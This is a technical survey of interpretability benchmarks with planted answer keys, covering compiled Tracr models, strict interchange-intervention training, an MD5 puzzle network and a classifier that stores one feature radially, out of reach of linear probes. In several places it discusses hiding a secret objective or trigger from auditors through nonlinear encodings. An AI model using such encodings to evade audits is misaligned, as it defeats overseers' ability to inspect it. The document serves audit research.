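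Conjunctive codes occur in Tracr networks, but only briefly. When a program computes the XOR of two bits, the MLP has one hidden neuron for each of the four combinations. Before that MLP, the XOR exists only as a combination of the bits. Inside it, the sum of two neurons gives the answer, and afterwards the XOR has its own dimensions. Tracr treats attention similarly. It does not allow heads that combine conditions on separate pairs of variables, and the suggested workaround is to create new variables whose values are pairs. To keep the XOR conjunctive for several layers, a builder would have to make every later block take both bits as inputs and recompute the combination.

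### Compilers since Tracr

Later compilers have extended what programs can do, but none of the systems described here offers a radial, onion or conjunctive variable. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops and a third variable type, the set, which may have several 1s in its list of dimensions at once. An ALTA program's MLP consists of rules such as "if this position is unfinished and its neighbour is finished, update the parity", with one hidden neuron per rule. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modified ALTA so that a two-valued variable takes up one dimension, as 0 or 1. In the hand-built transformers of *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), every coordinate of the residual stream is +1 or −1. Transformer Programs, which researchers train under constraints that let them extract Python code afterwards, are limited to categorical and numerical variables,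 according to *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026).

The closest thing to a curved code comes from the company Percepta, which in March 2026 described compiling a program interpreter into a transformer. According to @austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, the transformer stores memory addresses as points on a parabola. For instance, address i could be the point (i, i²). The attention score between this point and a query (2q, −1) is 2qi − i², which is highest when i = q, so the head retrieves address q.

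The curve makes more properties linear. For example, i² − 90i + 2000 is negative exactly when the number i is between 40 and 50, so a weighted sum can be used to test for that range, which is impossible on a plain axis.

Using non-orthogonal subspaces would not by itself make the code nonlinear either. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs networks that pack m yes-or-no features into roughly √m·log m dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. A linear map followed by a threshold at 1/2 still recovers every feature.

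In 2026 researchers began to compile programs into pretrained language models. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added arithmetic circuits to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B without any training. The modified models reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy, respectively, on six-digit problems. The circuits use extra coordinates appended to the residual stream (1,140 in Granite), so their variables are no harder to locate than Tracr's.

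Sah's method removes an obstacle to planting radial codes in real models. RMSNorm rescales activations by a factor that depends on the input, so a stored size of 2 may reach the next block as 0.1 or 20. Sah's circuits carry a reference value next to each stored number. Normalisation rescales both by the same factor, and the circuit recovers their ratio by adding many gates whose scales are spaced exponentially. This worked even when the factor varied more than 250-fold. A builder could use the same method to preserve a size that encodes a secret.

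Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, compiled a small story generator into 40 layers added to Qwen3.5-0.8B. They had trained the generator so that each of its hidden neurons outputs 1 if a whole number z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The compiled version computes this with two ReLUs:

ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

In the tested runs, the compiled network produced the same characters as the original generator. But training determined what the generator's neurons respond to, so the compiled network's builders can reproduce every calculation exactly without knowing what the neurons stand for. The builder of a test model therefore needs labels as well as an exact copy of the weights. A RASP program supplies these labels through its variable names.

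### Compression can replace the planted code

Tracr's networks are wasteful because they reserve dimensions for variables that most layers never use. Lindner's team tried to make them more compact and realistic by compressing the residual stream with a matrix W. Every block writes through W and reads through its transpose. The team trained only W, using a loss that penalized wrong final outputs and differences from the original model's output at each layer.

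The frac_prevs model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, but got worse below 6. At 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the task (is_x, frac_prevs and the input dimension for "x") mostly kept separate directions, although is_x and the input dimension for "x", which carry nearly the same information, overlapped. The position variables also overlapped, and training discarded the dimensions for a, b and c. Compressing to 8 dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, did not keep the variables the task needs.

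The result for sort_unique, a program that sorts a list without duplicates, was less reassuring. For each token, the program counts how many tokens are no larger, stores the resulting position in the sorted order as target_pos, and then moves the token there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means an exact match in direction. The team traced the gap to target_pos, which the original stores as a one-hot variable and the compressed model seems to store as a number along a single dimension.

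The planted ground truth was therefore wrong for the compressed model, although this could not be seen from the model's answers. An auditor who looked for the one-hot target_pos would not have found it, and a builder relying on the compiler's labels would have blamed the audit tool.

The change also affects what linear probes can read. With a list of five tokens, a probe on the one-hot version can tell from a single dimension whether a token belongs in third place. On the numerical axis, third place lies in the middle, with two places on each side. If that axis is the only trace of target_pos, a linear probe for "third place" has an AUC of 0.5, and compression would have accidentally turned a linearly readable property into a radial one.

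Compressing these networks further does not make them resemble language models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compressed Tracr models for reversing and sorting short sequences and estimated how many features they effectively used. The estimate settled at about 12 for reversal, where the compiled model had 45 dimensions, and at 10 for sorting. With fewer dimensions than that, the features did not start to share dimensions as they do in superposition, and performance eventually collapsed. According to the paper, this is because superposition needs sparse features, most of them inactive at any time, and these algorithms don't have them.

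Transferring a compiled program into a trained model can also make the ground truth less certain. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-large on three tasks while rewarding it whenever a linear map of its activations matched those of a Tracr model, so the planted variables were linear by design. The fine-tuned models scored between 95.0% and 99.9%, and adding noise to the planted subspace hurt them much more than adding noise in random directions. On inputs three times as long, accuracy was still 98.5% for checking brackets but only 2.8% for counting letters. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model may not represent the planted variables at all on inputs far from its training data.

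### A library of compiled programs

Scoring a tool fairly requires many test models, but RASP programs are awkward to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled networks. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest network has 2.7 million parameters.

A program entered the collection only after passing five checks. It had to run without errors, give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, pass Tracr's validator, compile into weights, and still give the right output on those inputs once compiled. The last three checks matter because Tracr does not convert every valid RASP program into an equivalent transformer.

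Language models wrote some of the programs, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest. In their 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of 101 tasks in RASP with five attempts at each, but solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. They attributed the gap to how little RASP code the models had seen, and expected it to shrink. Language models have improved greatly since, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) automatically generates programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP, from positive and negative examples, and also verifies them automatically.

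Compiling more programs with Tracr would not by itself produce nonlinear test models, because Tracr stores every variable in one of two linear formats.

### A hash function in 2,500 layers

The trading firm Jane Street published a hand-designed network and all its weights as a puzzle, and asked people to work out what it does. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input. Its designers made sure that nobody could find an input with a nonzero output by following gradients back from the output.

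A university student named Alex started with the final layers, as the puzzle suggested. All the weights were whole numbers, so nobody had trained the network in the usual way. The second-to-last layer contained the same weights three times over, with biases that went up by 1 from one copy to the next. The last layer combined the three copies with weights 1, −2 and 1. For a computed number v and a stored number x, that gives

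ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If v equals x, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, so the result is 1. If v is one larger, they are 0, −2 and 2, which add up to 0. The result is also 0 for every other whole number. The network does this for 16 bytes and adds a bias of −15, so the final neuron fires only if all 16 match.

An equality test like this detects a radial property. It responds to one point in a 16-dimensional space and switches off when the activations move away from that point in any direction. A linear probe for "all bytes match" would have been useless here, if only because fitting one requires examples of matching inputs, and Alex was still looking for one.

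Reading the rest of the network was much harder. Alex translated it into a system of equations with whole-number unknowns and gave it to a solver, which never finished. He then merged neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated one another, which cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but that was still too many. After he worked out the range of values each neuron could take, he switched to a solver for true-or-false formulas. It reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day and then made no further progress.

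Alex made progress by considering what the designer would need for a good puzzle. It would need a function that no solver could run backwards, and the obvious candidates were hash functions, which turn a text into a fixed-length number and are hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical periods, which fitted that idea. He entered some texts, computed several common hashes of each with ordinary software, and found that only MD5 matched the activations in the second-to-last layer.

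He later used a finer version of the same method. He ran an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of each intermediate variable, then found which neurons stored each variable by searching each block of the network for matching values. Such a search works for any encoding the searcher thinks of trying, but it needs a reference program, which an auditor looking for a secret objective does not have.

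Alex also discovered that the network computed the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters, because the circuit in the first seven layers that records the input's length did not carry over correctly from one byte to the next. Jane Street had designed every part of the network but did not know about this error. A builder should therefore test a handwritten model across its whole input range before using it as an answer key.

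Once Alex knew the function and the stored hash, he understood the network almost completely, but he still did not know which input would trigger it because MD5 cannot simply be run backwards. He found the input by trying pairs of English words, which worked only because the designers had deliberately chosen an easy phrase and left hints about its form. If the phrase had been long and random, someone could have understood the whole mechanism without ever finding the trigger.

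### Are compiled models a minimum bar?

Lindner's team advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Thurnherr and Scheurer explain that compiled weights are much sparser and simpler than trained ones, so a tool that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. By this reasoning, failing such a test is evidence against a tool, but passing it shows little about how the tool will perform on real models.

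In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide a harder test that is still linear. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. Each MLP's output is then a sum of 8 known vectors, as an SAE assumes. Even when an SAE was given the right number of latents and the right sparsity, the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one was only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. If SAEs recover directions this imperfectly when their assumptions hold, then reading a few orthogonal variables from a Tracr network is an easy test.

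The other half of the argument, that failure counts against a tool, is weaker. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might depend on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. Sparse dictionaries are plausibly one such method, because they look for features that are usually inactive, and the compression results suggest that the variables of a sorting program are not. An SAE that splits such a variable into odd pieces may still work well on a language model.

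Compiled networks can also be hard to interpret. Two kinds of solver failed on the MD5 network, although its parts were simple and its weights were whole numbers. The difficulty depends on both the program and the format of the model's variables, which a builder can adjust separately.

The exact answer key can also show where a method stops being informative. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compiled the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b" in two different ways, and the two networks agreed at all 98 output positions of the 30 possible inputs. Lžičař then removed a pair of directions that the compiler had used for an intermediate step and checked which pairs of directions could account for the effect. The true pair accounted for it almost exactly on inputs held out from the fit. Wrong pairs taken from other known variables left an error of at least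 0.67 on average, and even the best of 500 random pairs left an error between 0.009 and 0.058.

At the final output, however, all 500 random pairs did as well as the true one. The test also became uninformative for three of the four intermediate steps when Lžičař let each candidate mix its two directions freely. Sutter and colleagues had found that interchange interventions become uninformative under unrestricted nonlinear maps. In these compiled networks, linear mixing of two directions was enough to cause the same problem for a different intervention test.

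Tracr's programs may be less unrealistic than the way it stores their variables. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to remove the parts the task did not need. For models that worked on inputs longer than those in training, this often left a short, readable program. Ordinary training can therefore produce algorithms much like the ones people write in RASP, but it need not store their variables as Tracr does, as the change to target_pos showed. For this reason, *InterpBench* (2024) keeps the compiled circuits but trains new networks to follow them.

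## Networks trained to follow a prescribed circuit

Gradient descent can produce a network that follows a prescribed algorithm if the training loss covers the algorithm's intermediate steps as well as its answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training for this purpose. Researchers normally use interchange interventions to analyse finished networks, but this method uses them during training.

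### Training on swaps

The builder writes an algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network, such as an attention head. Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. The builder runs the algorithm on the base input, but with one variable set to the value it has on the source input. The builder also runs the network on the base input, replacing the activations of the part assigned to that variable with its activations on the source input. The loss measures how far the network's answer is from the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues proved that if this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network responds to swaps of that variable exactly as the algorithm does.

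Their smallest example computes "a AND b" for two bits, using two neurons:

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1, which happens only when both bits are 1. The algorithm's variables a and b correspond to h₁ and h₂. When a swap combines h₁ from the input (1, 0) with h₂ from (0, 1), the algorithm has a = b = 1 and outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. A single training update on one failed swap raised the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and adjusted the output weights and threshold, after which all 32 swaps worked.

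The repaired network still has a weight of 0.05 from b to h₁. If the four inputs are equally common, a linear probe on h₁ alone predicts b with an AUC of 0.75, although h₁ is supposed to hold only a. Perfect intervention accuracy therefore does not rule out linear copies.

### What the strict version adds

The original method swaps only the parts that have an assigned variable, so the loss does not directly limit what the other parts do. *InterpBench* (Gupta et al.) illustrates the problem with the function 3x + 2 and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit. The network can answer correctly and pass every swap of the assigned node while the other two still affect the output.

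A network can produce the same output as its prescribed circuit while also using nodes outside that circuit. For example, the assigned node might compute 3x + 2 while two others compute x and −x, and the network adds all three. The extra terms cancel as long as they come from the same input. But if x is 1 and a researcher replaces the second node's value with the one from x = 5, the output becomes 9 instead of 5. A tool that correctly reported the two extra nodes would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

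Gupta's team therefore trained with three losses, a method they call strict interchange intervention training:

- The behaviour loss compares the network's ordinary answers with the correct ones, so that the network cannot do well on swaps while failing at the task.
- The interchange loss compares answers after swaps of assigned parts, so that the network cannot reach the right answers by a different route.
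- The strictness loss swaps a part with no assigned variable and penalises any change in the answer, so that unassigned parts cannot do some of the work.

The strictness loss still lets an unassigned part contribute a constant, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. In the example, an unassigned node could supply the 2. Evan Anders (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that if training swapped only one unassigned part at a time, two unassigned heads could each compensate when the other was swapped. He instead swapped a random subset of the unassigned parts, including each with probability one half, and combined the three losses into a single update. Gupta's team adopted both changes for their later models.

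### A library of 86 trained circuits

*InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. The remaining model does indirect object identification. For example, it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In its simplified circuit, one step detects the repeated name, another passes this information on, and a third raises the scores of the other names.

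Each assigned part is a whole attention head or a whole MLP. The networks have up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so some heads have no assigned role. The team trained the 16 main program models until they scored 100% on validation data for both interchange intervention accuracy and the share of swaps of unassigned parts that leave the answer unchanged. The 69 models added later score between about 99.6% and 100%.

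In the main models, no unassigned part changed the answer in more than 9% of test swaps, and most never changed it. In models trained without the strictness loss, some unassigned parts had large effects.

Gupta's team also ran a harsher test, setting unassigned parts to zero one at a time. In a bracket-counting model, half of these parts each changed at least 75% of the answers when zeroed. The parts may have been supplying constant values, which zeroing removes. The team notes that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

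A second test replaced all the unassigned parts at once with their average values. The model for frac_prevs, Tracr's main example program, outputs fractions between 0 and 1. After the replacement, almost none of its outputs stayed within 0.05 of their original values, though 84.1% stayed within 0.25. Averaging leaves constant values unchanged, so they cannot explain the difference. Small effects that single swaps miss may add up, or the combination of averages may be too unlike anything the network normally computes. Either way, the prescribed circuit is a less exact answer key than a compiled network's circuit.

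### How the team tested realism

The first test, on frac_prevs, compared the output weights of the first MLP in three networks. Gupta's team made histograms of these weights for a network compiled by Tracr, one produced by strict training, and one trained only on the task. The KL divergence from the network trained only on the task, which would be 0 for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

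The second test used ACDC, a tool that works backwards from the output and removes connections that hardly affect the result. The team ran ACDC at many thresholds, replaced the nodes it excluded with their average values, and recorded the resulting accuracy. Across five tasks, these accuracies correlated at 0.80 between the strictly trained and ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 between the compiled and ordinarily trained ones.

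By both measures, strict training makes networks more like ordinary ones of the same size. But neither measures how the networks store their variables. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would destroy the computation but leave the histogram unchanged, and ACDC only identifies which parts matter. The tasks also vary in quality. Evan Anders judged that some did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation, and picked five of the models then public as the most robust.

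### Which tools found the circuits

Gupta's team scored five circuit-finding tools on the 16 main models by how well they ranked connections inside the circuit above those outside it. ACDC did best overall. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off unneeded nodes or connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection, and its integrated-gradients variant averages the gradients over several points between two inputs.

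| Tool compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The last column counts ties as half, so 0.5 means neither tool is better. ACDC clearly beat the node version of subnetwork probing, which earlier comparisons on fewer tasks had not shown. Its lead over the connection version is slight, and the p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence because it comes from one of ten pairwise comparisons.

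The training method may have influenced this ranking. Gupta's team found that the models had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfect scores, and small gradients disadvantage tools that rely on them.

For *MIB*, a wider benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a new model on indirect object identification. Plain edge attribution patching did reasonably well on it, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.78 depending on the replacement values. Replacing the value on each connection and measuring the exact effect scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, although this method was among the best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the exact method is slow. A tool's rank on one trained circuit therefore does not reliably predict its rank on another.

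### What whole-node swaps leave open

This training fixes where a variable is stored and what it does, but not how it is encoded, which is the main limitation for audits of hidden features. Suppose a head stores a bit B as a magnitude of 1 or 2 along some axis, the sign has no effect on the answer, and the next MLP reads the magnitude. Copying the head's whole output from the source run also copies the source's B, so the swap works just as it would if B had its own direction.

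If a builder re-encodes a node's outputs with any code that keeps different outputs distinct, and the later layers decode them, every swap gives the same answer as before. The three losses are therefore the same for a linear code and a radial one. Gradient descent may still favour linear codes, since later layers begin with weighted sums, but someone would have to check this in each model. The published answer key lists only the connections in each circuit.

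Gupta's team did not test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because each model does only one task and has too few features to show superposition. They suggested assigning variables to subspaces instead of whole heads, which would allow tests of SAEs and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns which directions to swap so that the network's answers change as an algorithm predicts.

Subspaces would locate B more precisely, but even a single axis can encode B in either the sign or the magnitude of its value. If the sign has no other effect, DAS could find the axis in both cases, while a linear probe would fail when the magnitude encodes B. Success with DAS is therefore weaker evidence of a linear encoding than DAS's use of linear subspaces suggests.

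Anders trained several circuits into one transformer as a step towards testing SAEs. The circuits share an MLP, and a token at the start of the input identifies the task. He ran out of time before training any SAEs. He also noted that if an SAE did not find the planted variables, the result would be hard to interpret, because the SAE might be at fault or the training might not have produced the intended circuit.

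Mueller and colleagues used their trained circuit only to score circuit-finding tools. They compared DAS and SAEs on ordinary language models, where the variables are hypotheses. For multiple-choice questions, for example, they assumed that a model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. For the position variable in Google's Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 77% interchange accuracy across layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected SAE features.

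Low scores are harder to interpret without ground truth. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, every method averaged between 29% and 33% on Gemma, which could mean either that Gemma does not add by carrying or that the methods miss the variable.

High scores raise a similar problem when the tool is flexible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. Average accuracy for the country a city belongs to rose from 58% to 70% on Llama 3.1 8B. Arad and colleagues warn that such functions may find variables that the model does not contain, as Sutter's team had shown. The more flexible version also used its extra network only during training, so the gain is not clear evidence that Llama stores countries nonlinearly. Test models with a known format would help, but the competition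 entries have no scores on the trained circuit.

### Prescribing the format as well

A builder could extend the training to make the network use a particular encoding format by swapping only part of a code. In the earlier code, the sign of x holds a bit A and its size holds B. The builder combines the base's sign with the source's size. For example, if x is −2 on the base input and +1 on the source input, the network continues with −1. The interchange loss then trains the network to give the answer that follows from the base's A and the source's B. A second kind of swap takes the sign from the source and the size from the base. The matched linear control exchanges the roles of A and B and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

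These swaps are nonlinear, but they avoid the problem Sutter's team found with flexible maps because the builder fixes the split into sign and size before training.

The network's answer must also depend on A, which the sign of x encodes. Otherwise, training could make every x positive, and a linear probe could then read B even though the size swaps would still work. If the answer depends on A, both signs have to occur. The axis then has an AUC of 0.5 for B, as long as A is balanced and independent of B and a single threshold on size separates the two values of B.

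Linear copies of B could survive elsewhere in the same layer. The strictness loss can stop the network from using them, but it doesn't penalize unused copies because they don't change the network's answers. To remove them, the builder could penalize differences between the average activations for B = 1 and B = 0, or add a loss that directly imposes the intended shape, and then train a new linear probe to check whether any copies remain. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for intervening on neural networks, supports training a network together with interventions, but the builder would have to write the new swaps and test whether gradient descent can satisfy all these losses at once.

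## A small classifier with one feature stored nonlinearly

BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety courses, already used a network with much the same encoding in its 2026 competition, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The sign of one value shows whether a sentence mentions food, and the size of that value shows whether the sentence mentions a country. Entrants had to find which feature the network stored unusually, explain the format, and then train their own model with a stranger format.

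### What the entrants received

The network starts with MiniLM, a pretrained sentence encoder whose weights stay fixed, which turns each text into 384 numbers. A five-layer MLP with ReLUs then uses these numbers to predict eight yes-or-no features: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. One text can have several of these features. For example, "Does Maria live in Peru?" is a question that names a person and a country. The network gets each feature right more than 95% of the time.

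The puzzle is about a hidden layer of 64 neurons, called layer L. Hoang (2026) describes it in *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a …* as the output of the third ReLU, while another solver places it after the second. They probably mean the same layer, but one of them counts from zero.

This network has no residual stream, so each layer receives only the previous layer's output, and any information about a sentence must pass through the 64 activations of layer L to reach later layers. The network's final output about countries is correct for about 96% of sentences, so layer L must contain that information. The first check on a planted encoding is whether the information is present, and here that check needs no separate decoder.

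BlueDot names 139 people who submitted correct answers, including the six prize-winners, and mentions 14 more who preferred not to be named, for a total of 153. The list doesn't include wrong answers, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it. The task was also much easier than a real audit, because entrants knew the layer, the eight candidate features, and that exactly one was nonlinear. An auditor looking for a secret objective may know none of this.

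BlueDot disclosed only that the model was trained to predict all eight features at once from short texts. It did not describe the loss, the method that made one feature nonlinear, or the resulting geometry, so all other evidence about the training and the geometry comes from the solvers' measurements.

### Seven probes succeed and one fails

One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict each feature from layer L. For seven features, both had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and the neural network's was 0.987.

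The seven other features are a partial control. They come from the same layer, training run and sentences, so the failure on "country" is not due to a badly chosen layer or too little data. A full control would need a matched linear version of the network.

Two other solutions reported accuracy instead of AUC, with linear probes for "country" scoring only 44.5% and 43%. Accuracy below 50% does not necessarily mean there is a usable signal in reverse. In the earlier code with two bits on one axis, for example, the rule "B = 1 if x is above 1.5" is right only a quarter of the time. When there is no useful slope for a probe to fit, its threshold is placed by chance, and a badly placed threshold can easily do worse than guessing.

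The solver who compared the two kinds of probe then tested several simple explanations, starting with the idea that "country" was a Boolean function of two other features, such as "food XOR person". There are 21 pairs among the other seven features, and the solver tried AND, OR and XOR on each. The best of the 63 combinations matched the country label for 51.2% of sentences, which is what chance would produce.

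Next, the solver assigned each sentence to the group whose average activations were closer. This was right 49.5% of the time, and the solver concluded that sentences with a country have no common centre. The result does not support that conclusion. The points equally far from two averages form a flat boundary, so the rule is a linear classifier and was bound to fail where the linear probe had failed. Two groups can share a centre and still differ in how far they spread around it.

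Ranking sentences by the length of the whole activation vector, shortest first, did better. Sentences with a country had shorter vectors, and the AUC was 0.79. But length measures distance from zero, and because a ReLU leaves no negative activations, zero is at a corner of the space the activations occupy, not in the middle of them. Length also depends on every other feature in the layer.

### From a quadratic probe to the food axis

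A quadratic probe can find a centre and an axis without either being specified in advance. On all 64 activations, it would need weights for 2,080 squares and pairwise products, more than the solver's 1,500 labelled sentences. The solver therefore kept only the eight directions along which the activations vary most, which left 36 squares and products. With these, the probe reached an AUC of 0.973. The AUC was 0.86 with two directions and levelled off at 0.99 with about twelve.

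The weights of such a probe describe a shape. After a suitable rotation, the quadratic part of the score becomes a sum of squares:

score = λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … + λ₈u₈²

Each u is a position along one of eight perpendicular axes. When λ is negative, moving away from the centre in either direction makes the probe less likely to predict a country. Seven of the eight values were negative. The largest in magnitude was −8.47 and the next was −2.58, so the probe's output depended mostly on one axis. That axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

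The solver then compared this axis with the directions of the linear probes for the other features. Its cosine similarity with the food direction was 0.87, and its similarity with every other feature's direction was at most 0.39 in absolute value. Finally, the solver dropped the quadratic probe, projected each sentence onto the food probe's direction and squared the result. This number predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

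Each of the four combinations of the food and country labels occurs between 365 and 386 times among the 1,500 sentences, so a correlation between the labels cannot explain the result. The network stores two unrelated features on one axis, as in the earlier arithmetic for two bits. The side of the axis indicates the food label, and a position close to the middle means that the sentence mentions a country.

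### Three descriptions of one structure

Other solvers described the same layer differently, and one prize-winner called it a bullseye. This solver trained a probe that linearly projected the 64 activations to a few numbers, then used a small nonlinear network to predict "country" from those numbers alone. With two numbers, the probe was right for 97.3% of sentences, about as often as a nonlinear probe on all 64 activations (96.7%). The two numbers define a plane, but the learned axes met at 61 degrees and had unequal lengths. This would have distorted distances, so the solver corrected for it before plotting the sentences.

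In the corrected plot, sentences with a country form four small groups near the centre and the others lie farther out, so distance from the centre shows whether a sentence has a country. The direction from the centre predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%.

A team of solvers described "country" as an XOR with food. They found the axis that separates countries from non-countries among sentences with the same food label, then multiplied each sentence's position along that axis by the sign for food. This raised linear accuracy for "country" from 43% to 93%.

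Eight invented points show how all three descriptions can be right. Let x be the position along the food axis and let the sign of y give sentiment:

| Country | Food | x | y | Size of x | Distance from centre | x times sign for food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | +1 | ±0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| yes | no | −1 | ±0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| no | yes | +2 | ±1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| no | no | −2 | ±1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |

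A threshold on any of the last three columns separates the two country groups perfectly. The size of x and the product of x with the food sign are the same number, since multiplying a value by its own sign removes the sign. Distance also depends on y, but here it puts the sentences in the same order.

The real outer sentences seem to lie mostly on two sides of the inner circle, not evenly around a ring. If they formed an even ring twice as wide as the inner circle, a third of them would fall in the middle band when projected onto one axis, and a probe using only that axis could be right at most 83% of the time. The prize-winner's probe was right 94.7% of the time using a single number. An even ring would allow that accuracy only if the outer sentences were much farther out than the plot suggests.

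The two descriptions give different predictions at points where no sentence's activations lie. At x = 0 and y = 3, for example, the size of x is zero, which would mean a country, but the distance from the centre is large, which would mean no country. The prize-winner tested the network at such points by moving activations across the plane while keeping the other 62 dimensions fixed. The network predicted a country inside an ellipse around the centre and no country outside it. Distance therefore describes the network's computation better, provided that it is weighted more heavily in some directions than in others. The quadratic probe's weights of −8.47 and −2.58 also support this, since they correspond to an ellipse about 1.8 times as long as it is wide.

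### Why the failed Boolean check is compatible with XOR

The Boolean check showed that "country" is not an XOR of other features, but the team was also correct to call it an XOR with food, because the second input to their XOR is not one of the eight labels. This input, p, is 1 when a sentence lies to the right of the midpoint of its own food group (the midpoints are +1.5 and −1.5 in the table).

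| x | Food | p | Food XOR p | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check compared "country" with pairs of labels and could not have found p, which describes where a point lies in the layer.

Describing "country" as the XOR of food and p is not very informative on its own, because any bit can be written as the XOR of food and some other bit. The description would be more informative to an auditor if the network stored p along its own direction. "Country" would then resemble disc colour in the Othello model, which looked nonlinear until Nanda found the two linear features that determine it.

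The measurements count against food and p having separate axes. If they did, every sentence would lie equally far out along the food axis, and the squared food projection would have an AUC of 0.5 for "country" instead of 0.976. An auditor could also fit a linear probe for p, which would have an AUC of 1 if p had its own direction but only 0.75 if the representation consisted only of the four positions in the table. The team's formula correctly decodes "country", but it doesn't reveal a second hidden feature.

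### Whether the network uses the distance

To test whether the network uses this distance, the prize-winner moved each sentence towards or away from the centre of the plane, without changing its direction from the centre or its other 62 dimensions. Moving inwards flipped the network's answer for 82.1% of sentences without a country, and moving outwards flipped it for 99.2% of sentences with one. The other seven predictions changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases.

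The difference between the two rates is unsurprising, because an inward move has to land inside a limited region, while an outward move only has to leave it. Both moves add a different vector for each sentence, so neither is steering in the usual sense.

Because the plane came from a probe, the prize-winner also checked which dimensions the network responds to. The gradient of the country output at layer L gives the direction in which a small change would affect the answer most. Across sentences, 97.3% of the variation in these gradients lay in two dimensions. The overlap between the plane they form and the probe's plane was 0.757, where 1 means identical and two random planes would score about 0.18. The probe had therefore found the right plane only approximately, which may be another reason some inward moves failed. Probes trained from other random starts did worse, and the weaker ones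 had an overlap of only about 0.33.

The XOR study used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to swap between inputs. The search found a single coordinate in layer L, and swapping that coordinate changed the network's answers. So the method can find the axis of a radial code in practice, even where linear probes fail.

In a last test, the prize-winner replaced every sentence's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy for "country" fell to 50.1%, while the other features lost at most about two percentage points. Food and sentiment can be read from the plane, but they must therefore also have copies outside it. The network has no other usable copy of "country". An unused nonlinear copy could still exist, since it would not affect the network's answers.

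Researchers often replace activations with their average to switch a feature off. In a bullseye, the average lies near the centre, where the network predicts a country. The replacement presumably made the network predict "country" for nearly every sentence, which is right for about half of them and would explain the figure of 50.1%. When a radial code stores an item at the centre, averaging switches the feature on, so an auditor who tried to disable a hidden trigger this way might activate it.

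### Readable one layer earlier and one layer later

The XOR team fitted linear probes for "country" at three successive layers:

| Layer | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before layer L | 99% |
| Layer L | 43% |
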